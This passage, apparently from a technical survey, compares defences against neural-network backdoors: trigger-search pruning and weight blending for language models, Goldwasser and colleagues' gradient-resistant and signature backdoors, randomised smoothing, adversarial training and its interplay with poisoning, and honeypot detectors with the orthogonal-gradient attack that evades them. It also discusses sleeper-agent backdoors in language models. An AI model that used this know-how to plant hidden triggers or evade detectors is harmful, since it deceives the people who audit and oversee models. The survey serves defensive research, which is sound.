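Other recent methods rely on different assumptions about where the backdoor is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, which first searches for any string that makes the model answer harmful requests. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without that string, finds the neurons whose activity differs most, and multiplies their weights by a small number. DeCNIP altered about 0.1% of the neurons and kept about 97% of the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

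The recovered strings were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the planted triggers, but the repair worked about equally well with either. Averaged over four published attacks and five models, the attack success rate fell from 65% to 2.9% with the recovered strings and to 2.5% with the planted triggers. One of the attacks was modelled on *Sleeper Agents* and used the phrase "Current year: 2024". The result is encouraging because competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge found many strings that worked but almost never the planted ones. A wrong string may be good enough for a repair, but it isn't always, since Khilar's backdoor survived the restoration of all the weights that had revealed its trigger.

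In the same comparison, fine-tuning left an average success rate of 23%. The rate was between 1% and 3% on three of the five models, about the same as with DeCNIP, but more than 50% on the two Llama models. On a much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, DeCNIP reduced the success rate from 57% to 7%.

Lethe, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, tries to remove a backdoor without looking for it. The defender trains a clean model on about a tenth of the original training data and blends its weights with those of the suspect model. This dilutes the backdoor, which only the suspect model has, but preserves the ordinary abilities that both models share. Lethe also adds short definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. On the attack with scattered trigger words, which had survived fine-tuning completely, blending alone cut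 the success rate from 100% to 13%, the definitions alone cut it to 98%, and the two together cut it to 3%. A backdoor that responded to topics spread over a conversation was harder to remove, and still worked 16% of the time on a DeepSeek-R1 model.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attack adapted to Lethe. The attack succeeded 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. On the Llama-2 model the rate rose from 3% to 15%, so the defence weakened but still worked most of the time. One adaptive attack is a modest test, given that Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector failed but their second succeeded.

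Blending needs a clean model with the same architecture, and BEEAR needs a good guess about the bad reply. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid both requirements. It teaches the suspect model new, harmless associations and then makes it forget them. The paper reports that this makes the model forget older backdoors too, leaving an attack success rate of about 1%. The repair needs no clean model, but the test for whether a model needs repair compares it with one.

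Model owners sometimes plant a backdoor of their own as a watermark, and the first version of Rachapudi and colleagues' method erased it. That version made the model forget in the standard way, by increasing the loss on the unwanted examples. A method that removes planted behaviour without identifying it can't be expected to spare the behaviour the owner wanted. To preserve the watermark, the researchers had to develop a gentler way to make the model forget.

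### Networks that gradient descent can't change

Many of these repairs use gradient descent, and a dishonest trainer can prepare for that. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors that anyone can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever loss function the defender chooses. The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, but is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

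The construction starts with three copies of the network that read the same input and each output 0 or 1. A new final unit takes a majority vote by adding the three outputs and giving 1 if the total is at least 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of a small change to one weight. Changing a weight inside one copy affects only that copy's output. If that output flips from 1 to 0, the other two still add up to 2, and the final answer is still 1. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't change the answer either, because the three copies always agree. Their total is 0 or 3, and any threshold between those gives the same answer. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, so a training step leaves every weight unchanged, and any backdoor in the original network remains.

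We can conclude little from this about ordinary networks, because the proof relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1. Most networks use ReLUs or smooth functions and give probabilities. If a trainer averaged three copies of such a network, changing one weight to raise one copy's probability by 0.03 would raise the average by 0.01, and gradient descent could use that increase. Networks of 0-or-1 units are hard to train by gradient descent in any case, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump.

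The defender would also notice that fine-tuning hadn't changed a single weight, which is very suspicious. They could then train a new network to imitate the suspect network on clean inputs, which doesn't require the suspect network to have a gradient. The theorem still shows that no guarantee for fine-tuning can cover every network a dishonest trainer might deliver.

Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor resists fine-tuning in a way that could carry over to ordinary ReLU networks. The signature checker stays inactive unless the input contains a valid signature. If it ends in a ReLU, its weights get no gradient from inputs without one, as with the three-token detector. The defender can't include a triggering input in the training data, even by luck, because that would mean forging a signature. Pruning might still work, since the checker's last unit would be inactive on all clean data.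 It remained an open question whether the backdoors hidden in random first-layer weights could be made to survive gradient descent.

### Correcting a program without inspecting it

Removal without detection, as defined in the 2024 paper, means leaving the suspect model unchanged and running it on different inputs. The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the last six digits. It gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user doesn't ask P for the sum directly. The user picks a random number u and makes three calls:

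1. Ask P for x + u.
2. Ask P for y − u.
3. Ask P to add the two results.

u cancels out. If x is 17, y is 25 and u is 600,000, a correct program returns 600,017, then 400,025 (because 25 − 600,000 wraps around), and finally 42.

It no longer matters if P is always wrong about 17 + 25, because the user is very unlikely to ask P for that sum. If each of the three calls to P is wrong at most 15% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15% + 15% + 15% = 45%, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with a fresh u each time and takes the majority answer. After 1,001 runs, the chance that this answer is wrong is below 0.1%, even if all the wrong runs give the same result.

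The random scatter is essential. An attacker could make P wrong on every sum beginning with 17. These are only a millionth of all possible additions, but the first call would then fail for every u. To defend a model against a dishonest trainer, each question has to look like a random draw from all possible inputs. The trainer can then spoil the answers only by making the model inaccurate in general, which an ordinary test would reveal.

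### Which functions does this cover?

Goldwasser and colleagues found such questions for functions that are close to linear. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of n measurements, and the defender wants it for a particular input x*. The defender draws a line through x*, picks two points on it, and queries the suspect model at both. The defender then fits a straight line to the two outputs and reads off its value at x*. The defender repeats this with new lines through x* and takes the median of the results. The defender chooses the points so that each is a uniformly random input on its own, even though the two are related.

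The method's weakness is that it needs very precise answers from the model. In many dimensions the two points tend to be far from x* and close to each other, so extrapolating from them to x* magnifies a small error in either answer. To get within δ of the right value, the theorem requires most of the model's answers to be within δ/(20n). With 1,000 measurements, the answers must be 20,000 times as precise as the result. In return, the number of questions doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

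The same method works for polynomials of degree d in n variables, with d + 1 points on each line, but the loss of precision grows roughly as (nd²)ᵈ. For a quadratic in 1,000 variables, the loss is about 16 million, ignoring constant factors.

The paper also covers some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely. Such a function is a weighted sum of a few parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh examples with true labels. The defender takes only the list of parities from the suspect model, and the attacker can't change that list without making the model wrong too often. But for a tree of depth up to six, the guarantee requires the model to be wrong on no more than about seven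 inputs in a million. For somewhat deeper trees, as n grows, this defense is much faster than any known way of learning from examples alone.

This guarantees that the defender gets nearly the same answers whichever sufficiently accurate model the trainer delivers. The answers can still be wrong, but the trainer can't choose where. The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a sample. It also requires the true labels to have the assumed structure, such as being close to linear, which the defender must judge from prior knowledge of the task. The trainer can't affect that structure, because the true labels don't depend on the model.

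The attacker may choose x*, which is more realistic than the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, where the trigger was random and the attacker chose only the task. But the required structure is a strong assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the labels have no structure, querying the suspect model helps no more than having the same number of labelled examples, up to a constant factor, so the defender might as well train a new model. Photographs have some structure, but nobody can tell whether a picture shows a cat from the labels of two random pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that this approach could one day help with real models.

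### Smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's answer with a vote or average over noisy copies of the input, also needs no detection and no access to the weights. But it runs the model on inputs close to x*, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers on all of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The seller might offer tax evaders a small change that gets their return approved, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Or the seller might keep a secret list of favoured people whose returns always pass. In the second case, the seller can make the model approve every return that resembles a favoured person's, so all the noisy copies of that person's return get the same wrong answer. These returns are a negligible share of the total, so the model's accuracy hardly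 changes.

Smoothing can stop the seller's other scheme if the change to the return is small enough. Goldwasser and colleagues proved how small in 2022, for a model h that gives a score between −1 and 1. Let h̃(x) be the average score over copies of x with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ. Then for any two inputs,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. To be sure that a trigger can't move the score by more than 1, half of its range, the defender needs a σ at least 3.84 times the distance that the trigger moves the input.

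That is a lot of noise. To cover the standard CIFAR-10 budget, a distance of 1.74, σ would have to be about 6.7, but the whole brightness range is only 1. Even the nearly invisible signature described earlier changes a photograph by a distance of up to 0.18, which would require a σ of 0.68.

The bound is pessimistic because it covers every possible model. In practice, noise of a few brightness steps would scramble the lowest digits and invalidate an ordinary signature. But an attacker who expects this can encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so it survives noise much smaller than the trigger.

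The theorem also limits the loss of accuracy, and this part does need assumptions about the task. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region of d-dimensional space, and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most

2Lσ√d

to the average error. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the error at most triples. With 10,000 input values and an original error of 0.05, their formulas allow a σ of 0.5. They then guarantee that a trigger can't move the score by more than a quarter, provided it moves the input no further than 0.033. That is about the same as changing a single pixel value by 8 brightness steps.

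The robustness guarantee doesn't depend on this part of the theorem. The defender can smooth the model, measure its accuracy on clean examples, and increase the noise level σ as long as the accuracy stays acceptable. An attacker who knows the chosen σ can use a trigger too large for the guarantee to cover. Goldwasser and colleagues leave those triggers to other checks, because a large change to an input should be easier to notice. That is reasonable for a doctored tax return, but a yellow Post-it on a stop sign is also a large change, and few people would find it suspicious.

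## Does a defence against one attack help against the other?

Some defences against one attack also help against the other, which matters to a company that trains on public data and serves the public, because it faces both attacks at once. For example, randomised smoothing came out of research on adversarial examples but also blocks backdoor triggers that change an input only slightly. However, the best-known defence against adversarial examples can make a backdoor easier to plant. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers tested between 2020 and 2024, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to current models.

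### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. The images came from three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To poison them, the researchers added a patch to the corner of some images of one class and left every label correct. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 for ImageNet. The attack succeeded if the patch later made the network assign images of other classes to that class.

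| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training made a backdoor attack that had almost always failed succeed two-thirds of the time. It also strengthened subtler attacks on CIFAR-10, where the success rate of a one-pixel trigger rose from 31% to 70%. With the poisoning rate cut from 5% to 1%, success still rose from 15% to 89%. A training method that provides provable robustness also raised the backdoor's success rate on digits, from 36% to 92%. Adversarial training had a smaller effect when the digit network had extra layers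 meant to filter out noise, raising the rate from 10% to 21%.

Weng and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of feature each network learns. They mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the networks' answers and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on shapes a person would recognise. A patch is also a robust feature, meaning that small pixel changes can't remove it. If it is 200 brightness steps brighter than the pixels around it, an attacker who may change each pixel by 8 steps can only reduce the contrast to 184. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on faint textures but not on the patch, so the network relies on the patch more.

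Adversarial training raised the success of one of their triggers on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 72%, even though the researchers describe that trigger as non-robust. The trigger removed the blue from a small area, which people hardly notice. But changing a blue value from 150 to 0 far exceeds a budget of 8 steps, so the trigger is robust in the sense that matters during training.

The experiment used a deliberately weak attack. When the poisoned images had false labels, as in BadNets, the patch already worked 98% to 100% of the time after ordinary training, so adversarial training could hardly make the attack more successful. Adversarial training can also help. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that succeeded every time after ordinary training succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the amount of poison grew, the adversarially trained network's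 error on its own training set rose from 2% to 33%, while its error on clean test images never exceeded 6%, which suggests that the network never learned the poisoned examples.

Both results make sense if the outcome depends on whether the attack used in training can destroy the trigger. A network can lower its worst-case loss by relying on a pattern only if the attack can't erase or forge that pattern. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the kind of attack and its budget in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, and their results fit this explanation. Training on spatial adversarial examples, which shift or distort a picture instead of changing its brightness, gave notable protection against patch triggers, but they needed a hybrid of methods to protect against a wider range of backdoors.

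A more recent backdoor, from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), fits this account less well. Its trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, the kind of change that adversarial training should neutralise. Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks of three designs much more robust to the usual gradient attack, but it did not lower the backdoor's success rate. High adversarial robustness is therefore no evidence that a network is free of backdoors, even ones with small triggers.

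Weng and colleagues also tried backdoor defences on their networks. Two of these filter out training images with unusual activations. With ordinary training, false labels and 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, 24% of the images removed by one filter were poisoned, compared with 100% for the other. With adversarial training and correct labels, both figures were about 10%. Neural Cleanse, however, worked better on the adversarially trained network. After a repair using the trigger pattern it recovered, a backdoor with a complicated watermark trigger still worked 39% of the time in the ordinary network and 1% in the adversarially trained one. The researchers suggest combining Neural Cleanse with adversarial training. But each of these comparisons changes the labels as well as the training, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributed.

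### Erasing a backdoor with adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are more clearly useful once the network has learned the backdoor. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran an attack that tries to make the network give any wrong answer. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the wrong answers were spread about evenly over the other nine classes, roughly 11% each. On a backdoored network, more than 40% of the wrong answers were the backdoor's target class, although the attack did not use the trigger.

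The adversarial examples also resembled triggered images inside the network. One of the backdoors, WaNet, is triggered by a slight warping of the image. The researchers measured the distance between adversarial and triggered images in the activations of a late layer. The distance was 48 for adversarial examples made against a clean network and 16 for those made against the backdoored one. The researchers suspect that planting a backdoor leaves some neurons that push strongly towards the target class, and that a gradient search finds these neurons because they offer the quickest way to a wrong answer.

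They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern P to ℓ training images, and let r be the change that an adversarial attack makes to an input. The length of the part of r that lies along P, divided by the whole length of r, is at least

(√2 − 1)a / √( (√2 − 1)²a² + (a + c)² ),

where a = ℓ|P|², and c is a positive number that shrinks as the classifier separates the clean classes more clearly. Mu and colleagues conclude that r is very similar to the trigger, but the formula guarantees less than that. However much poison there is, the bound stays below 0.38, which allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between the two. That is still far more than chance, since a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically score about 0.02.

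The repair uses a small set of clean images:

1. For each image, compute an adversarial example against the suspect network.
2. Fine-tune the network on these altered images with their correct labels.
3. Fine-tune it on the unaltered images to restore its clean accuracy.

The altered images substitute for triggered ones, so the second step weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Ordinary unlearning relies on the same principle, but it requires recovering the trigger first, and some triggers have no fixed pattern to recover.

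The repair used clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. It cut the success rates of five backdoors on CIFAR-10 from about 99% or more to between 0.5% and 1.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Neural Cleanse did slightly better against BadNets, leaving a success rate of 0.8%, but it had no effect on the two backdoors whose triggers vary from image to image.

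A second version is for defenders who have the poisoned training set but don't know which images are clean. It repairs the network with a random sample of the set, then compares the repaired network with the original on every training image. Images on which the two networks agree are probably clean, so they form the sample for the next round. This worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 except against BadNets, which still succeeded 11% of the time. A few poisoned images are enough to keep that backdoor working, and the method doesn't filter out all of them.

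These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the settings of the adversarial attack separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present can't do. They also tested only published backdoor attacks that nobody had adapted to this repair. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor shows how an adapted attack could survive it. Nobody without the key can find an input that activates this backdoor, so a gradient search wouldn't move towards one and the fine-tuning would have no relevant examples to train on.

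The repair is consistent with the trade-off because the training data differ. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned images stayed in the training set and kept reinforcing the connection between the patch and the target class. The repair uses mostly clean images, and the altered ones that imitate the trigger have the right labels. A developer therefore takes a risk by running adversarial training on unchecked data, but can benefit from running it afterwards on a small, checked set.

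### One procedure for both attacks

Once the backdoor is gone, fine-tuning on adversarial examples is adversarial training. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the repair in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, hoping to produce a network that resists both attacks. They averaged the weights from successive rounds, added another filter for poisoned images, and trained the network to have a high loss on the images that the filters catch so that it forgets the trigger. The full procedure reduced BadNets' success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.4% without a clean dataset.

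They also tested the additions one at a time on a network with a different backdoor, whose trigger is a second image blended faintly into the input image.

| Procedure | Backdoor success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 0.2% |
| Original repair | 1.15% | 50.6% |
| With averaged weights | 0.84% | 56.7% |
| With the extra filter | 1.02% | 61.1% |
| With the forgetting step | 0.48% | 50.7% |
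| With all three | 0.55% | 59.4% |

The forgetting step more than halved what was left of the backdoor but did not improve robust accuracy. The extra filter improved robust accuracy the most and hardly affected the backdoor. So although one procedure improves both kinds of robustness, the gains come partly from different parts of it.

In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the full procedure reached 76% robust accuracy, compared with 77% for ordinary adversarial training. Both figures look too high, since the best network on the standard test gets only 75%. Niu and colleagues attacked their networks only with projected gradient descent, and their test must have been much easier than the standard one. The comparison is some evidence that the two methods are about equally effective, but it is not evidence that either network would classify three quarters of strongly attacked images correctly.

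### Can adversarial detectors catch triggers?

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tried four adversarial-example detectors on inputs with backdoor triggers. The first adds random noise to the network's weights and counts how often the prediction changes. The second predicts the class from the activations at each layer and checks for unusual changes in that prediction from one layer to the next. The third, kernel density estimation, measures how close an input's activations are to those of normal images with the same predicted class. The fourth estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which depends on the spread of distances from an input to its nearest normal neighbours.

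The backdoors came from the BadNets method, and the adversarial examples from a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner. Each cell gives the AUC for adversarial examples, then for triggered inputs.

| Detector | Digits | Road signs | Faces, patch | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.85, 0.81 |
| Switches between layers | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.96 |
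| Kernel density | 0.85, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.99 | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.71 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.76 |

Before rounding, the triggered inputs were easier to detect in ten of the 16 comparisons, harder in five and equal in one. Jin and colleagues attribute the easier detection to one trigger having to work on every image. An attacker who computes a separate change for each image can stop as soon as that image crosses the boundary between classes. A fixed trigger has to move every image across, so it makes a larger change, and most images end up far beyond the boundary, with activations unlike those of genuine members of the class.

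The kernel density detector, for example, scores an input by averaging exp(−d²/σ²) over normal images, where d is the input's distance to each image in activation space and σ is a constant. With σ = 1, a distance of 1 contributes 0.37, a distance of 1.5 contributes 0.11 and a distance of 3 contributes 0.0001. An input slightly farther from the normal images therefore gets a much lower score.

The same property defeats some other detectors. Adversarial examples near the boundary often change class when the defender blurs the picture or adds noise to it, and several detectors look for this. Triggered inputs keep the wrong class under these changes, so two detectors of this type failed on them. The weight-noise test also had to be reversed to detect triggers. The reversed test adds enough noise to the weights to change the answers on most normal images, then flags the inputs whose answers stay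 the same.

Distance from the boundary can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) pushed adversarial examples further past the boundary by requiring the model to misclassify them with higher confidence. The local-dimensionality detector then caught fewer than 2% of them, although the greater distance should have made them easier to catch. The watermark trigger also has to work on every face, yet three of the four detectors did worse on it than on adversarial examples. Jin and colleagues attributed this to the trigger being spread over the entire picture.

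There is little reason to expect the advantage to hold against an attacker who knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated the kernel density detector with adversarial examples in 2017. Someone who plants a backdoor has even more freedom, because they can train the network to give triggered inputs normal-looking activations. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes an attack of this kind on a CIFAR-10 network. The backdoor worked 81% of the time, but disguising it lowered the network's accuracy on clean inputs to 76%.

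### Honeypots

Shan and colleagues had already put to use the drift that Mu and colleagues later described. If searches for adversarial examples tend to fall into a backdoor, the owner of a network can plant one deliberately and watch for inputs that resemble it. They call this a honeypot, after the decoy computers that security teams set up to attract intruders. It works in three steps:

1. The owner adds a faint pattern to some training images, gives them the label of the class to be protected, and trains the network on them along with the clean images.
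2. The owner runs many images with the pattern through the network and averages their activations just before the output. This average is the honeypot's signature, S.
3. When the network is in use, it compares the activations h of each input with S by computing h · S / (|h| |S|), which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and rejects the input if the result is too high.

The planted pattern creates a large dip in the attacker's loss, so a search that follows the gradient tends to end there instead of at one of the network's natural weaknesses. The researchers planted a honeypot for every class in four networks, including one that recognised 1,283 faces. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the networks caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six attacks, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. Access to the original network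 without honeypots hardly helped an attacker, because at most 3% of the adversarial examples made on it worked on the protected one.

Neural Cleanse didn't find the honeypots because it looks for one unusual class, and here every class had a backdoor. This suits the owner, but a buyer scanning such a network for malicious backdoors would have the same trouble. The researchers proved that an adversarial example resembling the honeypot will succeed, but not that every attack has to produce such an example.

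Carlini used that gap. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, describes how he broke the basic version in two and a half hours. His attack alternates between two kinds of step. While the network still gives the right answer, the attack changes the image to make it wrong. Once the answer is wrong, the attack changes the image to look less like the signature. The two kinds of step often undo each other, so he removed from the first kind the part that affects the detector. If g is the gradient of the classifier's loss and k is the gradient of the detector's score, the step follows

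g − ( g · k / |k|² ) k.

With g = (3, 4) and k = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). A small step in that direction still raises the loss but leaves the detector's score unchanged. The attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02, so the detector almost always scored adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones.

The attacker doesn't need to know the signature either. The defence works by making ordinary adversarial examples resemble it, so an attacker can get a good estimate by generating a batch of these examples and averaging their activations.

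In response, Shan and colleagues planted several honeypots per class and computed the signature from a random selection of neurons, which the owner can keep changing. On digits, using only 5% of the neurons cut the attack's success from nearly 90% to 40%. Less than a year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) used a refined form of the same method to attack a version with random neurons on CIFAR-10, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with the 2% that Shan and colleagues had reported. Even a detector that rejected half of all clean images missed more than 90% of their attacks.

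A similar defence for text, DARCY, plants honeypots to detect fixed phrases that fool a classifier on many inputs. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) evades it by choosing phrases whose activations resemble those of harmless text.

Decoys may work better against backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* trains a network on poisoned data so that it learns the poisoned and clean images through separate branches. This defence cut the disguised backdoor's success rate from 81% to 1.9% and raised clean accuracy to 90%. The attacker in that test had designed the poison to defeat the separation, so the result is more convincing than one against standard attacks. But it comes from one small network, and the first honeypots also withstood their designers' own adaptive attacks.

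### Language models

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses "honeypot" differently, to mean an answer to a harmful request that an automated judge tends to flag as harmful but that would be useless to a criminal. Training discourages these answers along with the truly harmful ones, but it also pushes the probability of the useless answer above that of the harmful one by a set margin. If a jailbreak gets through, the model is more likely to give an answer that doesn't work. The researchers report that jailbreaks also succeed less often in most settings. The method plants no trigger, so its results don't show whether a deliberate backdoor can protect a language model from jailbreaks.

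Other experiments have tried to remove backdoors with defences against adversarial examples. Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents, but latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations, made safety training better at removing backdoors.

The repair method DeCNIP comes closest to what Mu and colleagues did with images, because it can repair a model using whatever string a jailbreak-style search finds, even if that string isn't the planted trigger. Weng and colleagues measured whether training a model to resist attacks makes it easier to poison, but none of these experiments does.

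### Help, harm and no clear effect

Adversarial training appears in every row below because its effect depends on when the defender uses it and what kind of trigger the attacker chose.

| Effect | Cases | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Fine-tuning a backdoored network on its own adversarial examples; adversarial training that can destroy the trigger; attacking a language model's activations during safety training; detectors based on activations, used on small patch triggers | Few tests against attackers who know the defence |
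| Harm | Adversarial training on poisoned images with correct labels and a trigger too strong for the training attack to erase | Small image classifiers, mostly in 2020 |
| No clear effect | Adversarial training against a trigger that is itself an adversarial perturbation, or against sleeper agents; detectors that blur an input or add noise to it, used on triggers; honeypots, once the attacker knows about them | A different version of the defence might still work |
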